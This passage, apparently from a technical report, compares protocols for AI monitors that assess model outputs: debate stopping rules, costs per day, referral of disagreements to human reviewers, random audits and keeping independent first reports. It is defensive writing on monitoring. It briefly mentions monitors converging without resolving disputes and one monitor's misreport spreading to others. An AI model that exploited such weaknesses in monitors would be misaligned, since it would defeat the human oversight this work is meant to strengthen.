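| Low entropy (Bilgin and colleagues) | Ten-option questions, seven Qwen2.5 agents | Fewer tokens than a majority rule | 53.8%, against 51.4% for a unanimity rule |
| Convergence of votes (Pecerskis and Smirnovs) | AIME problems, smaller models | 3.8 rounds, against 6 | 80.0%, against 82.5% |
| Convergence of votes (Pecerskis and Smirnovs) | AIME problems, larger models | 2.7 rounds, against 5 | 90.0%, against 91.1% |
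| Sequential test (Morandi) | School mathematics | 1.01 rounds, against 5 | 97.0%, against 99.0% |
| Sequential test (Morandi) | Multiple-choice questions | 7.99 rounds, against 5 | 94.2%, against 93.8% |
| Trained moderator (Hu and colleagues) | Five benchmarks, two Llama-3.1-8B debaters | Fewer rounds than before its training | 57.3% on average, against 52.0% for majority voting |

Pecerskis and Smirnovs' rule stops the exchange when a convergence score reaches 0.9. The score is highest when each model splits its full budget of votes equally between the other two models' answers. An adjustment makes it harder to stop in rounds that usually have lower accuracy. They compare the rule with the fixed number of rounds that turned out best, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

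The sequential test saved almost four rounds on school mathematics but added three on multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, the judge's average score was 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one, so the scores couldn't separate the two and almost every debate ran to the limit. Morandi considers it a strength that a developer can discover this problem from a small set of past debates, but used only 40 per benchmark. At the error rates in the main test, about two of the 40 multiple-choice debates would have ended in a wrong answer, and probably no more than one of the mathematics debates. A vote on the first answers was at least as accurate as the sequential test on both benchmarks and needed only three model calls.

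Training improved Hu and colleagues' moderator mainly by helping it choose better answers. Out of 500 cases from the MMLU test of general knowledge, the number in which a debater had given the correct answer by the time the moderator stopped the debate fell from 385 before training to 351 after. But the number in which the moderator rejected that correct answer fell from 77 to 15. When the moderator decided only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, average accuracy was 52.3%, almost the same as majority voting without the moderator.

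A developer could instead ask each monitor for the probability that the other's next report will surprise it, and stop the exchange when both probabilities are very low. The proof that repeated announcements end in agreement suggests this rule, because ideal monitors can predict each other's reports once they have nothing left to learn from each other. In the nine-scenario case, before either estimate had changed, monitor 2 still gave a probability of 1/4 to hearing a different report, which could have shown the developer that the exchange wasn't over. The rule would work only if language models can make such forecasts accurately.

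### A budget for 10,000 outputs a day

Suppose three monitors assess 10,000 outputs a day, and each report takes one model call.

| Protocol | Model calls per day |
|---|---|
| First reports only | 30,000 |
| First reports, and a revision for the 20% of outputs where they differ most | 36,000 |
| One report and one revision for every output | 60,000 |
| Five rounds | 150,000 |
| 500 rounds | 15,000,000 |

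The last row uses Aaronson's worst-case limit for two monitors that must be within 10 points of each other in 90% of cases. It takes 250 times as many calls as one report and one revision. Morandi's five-round debates took 42 to 53 seconds, and at that speed 500 rounds would take more than an hour for each output. An agent would have to wait that long before each action that needed the monitors' approval.

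Many developers can afford one report and one revision. Ipeirotis and Rizakos spent about $0.29 per exam on grading in the fall and $0.96 in the spring, including a final synthesis by another model call. At those prices, monitoring 10,000 outputs a day would cost $2,900 to $9,600 daily. Longer protocols soon become expensive even for research. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) limited its tests of multi-agent judges because more than ten rounds per item would have cost too much with frontier models.

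### Three uses for a remaining disagreement

Suppose the monitors still disagree about 300 of the 10,000 outputs after one revision. The developer could run more rounds, show every monitor all the evidence, or ask a person to decide.

| Response | Cost for 300 outputs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three more rounds | 2,700 model calls | The monitors agree without learning anything |
| One new report from each monitor after reading all the evidence | 900 longer model calls | The monitors misread the evidence in the same way |
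| Referral to a person | 25 hours, at five minutes each | The reviewer is slow or wrong |

More rounds will probably produce agreement whether or not the monitors have resolved their dispute. In Bokov and colleagues' experiment, 96% of the exchanges that began with a dissenting vote ended in unanimity. If a developer sends for review only the disagreements that remain after several rounds, most disputes will disappear before anyone looks at them.

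Sharing the evidence takes fewer calls than exchanging estimates and can settle cases that exchanging estimates never would, such as the payload and the decoder. It is worth trying before calling in a person, as long as the evidence is short enough for each monitor to read properly.

Human reviewers are the scarcest resource, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which cases to refer to them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos refer an exam if the revised totals from Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than 1 point out of 20, or if Gemini's is more than 2 points from the midpoint of the other two. They treat Gemini differently because it still graded more leniently than the others after revision. In the spring, this rule picked out one exam in 37.

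Early disagreement can help identify cases that need more attention. Pecerskis and Smirnovs simulated a system that used their smaller models' convergence scores after two rounds to send the lowest-scoring 32% of questions to larger models. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 87.2%, compared with 83.2% with the same number of questions chosen at random. The score after one round was almost as informative. A question the smaller models got right had a higher score than one they got wrong 77% of the time after one round and 80% after two.

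Referring disagreements for review can't catch errors that all the monitors share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two clinicians assessed 50 responses to medical questions. When a response needed approval from only two of the four judges, the panel passed 16 that the stricter clinician had rejected. Requiring all four to approve cut that number to eight or nine. Disagreement among the judges was therefore a good reason to review a response, but reviewing only disagreements would have missed the responses that all four wrongly approved.

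A developer should therefore also have people check a random sample of the outputs on which the monitors agree. This finds rare errors slowly. If 20 of the other 9,700 outputs were harmful, checking 100 a day would turn up about one every five days.

### Keeping the first reports

Each monitor should make its first report before seeing any other monitor's, and the developer should keep these reports after the monitors revise them. Once a monitor has seen another's estimate, its own report is no longer separate evidence. In the earlier case with a 1% base rate, independent reports of 20% and 30% combine to 91%. If the second monitor sees the 20% first and replies with 91%, a system that treats 20% and 91% as independent will count the first monitor's evidence twice and arrive at 99.6%. Independent first reports also prevent one monitor's misreport from influencing the others before they have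 made their own estimates.

The first reports also record disagreements that revision hides. In the fall exams, Gemini's first scores averaged almost 3 points above the midpoint of the other two models' scores, enough to trigger the referral rule on a typical exam. Much of that gap came from Gemini's general leniency, not from anything about a particular student. A developer who has the first reports can subtract each monitor's usual bias and refer the cases with the largest remaining differences.

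They also let the developer check, on cases with known outcomes, whether the revised reports are more accurate than a simple combination of the first ones. If the revised reports are no more accurate, dropping the revision would halve daily calls from 60,000 to 30,000.
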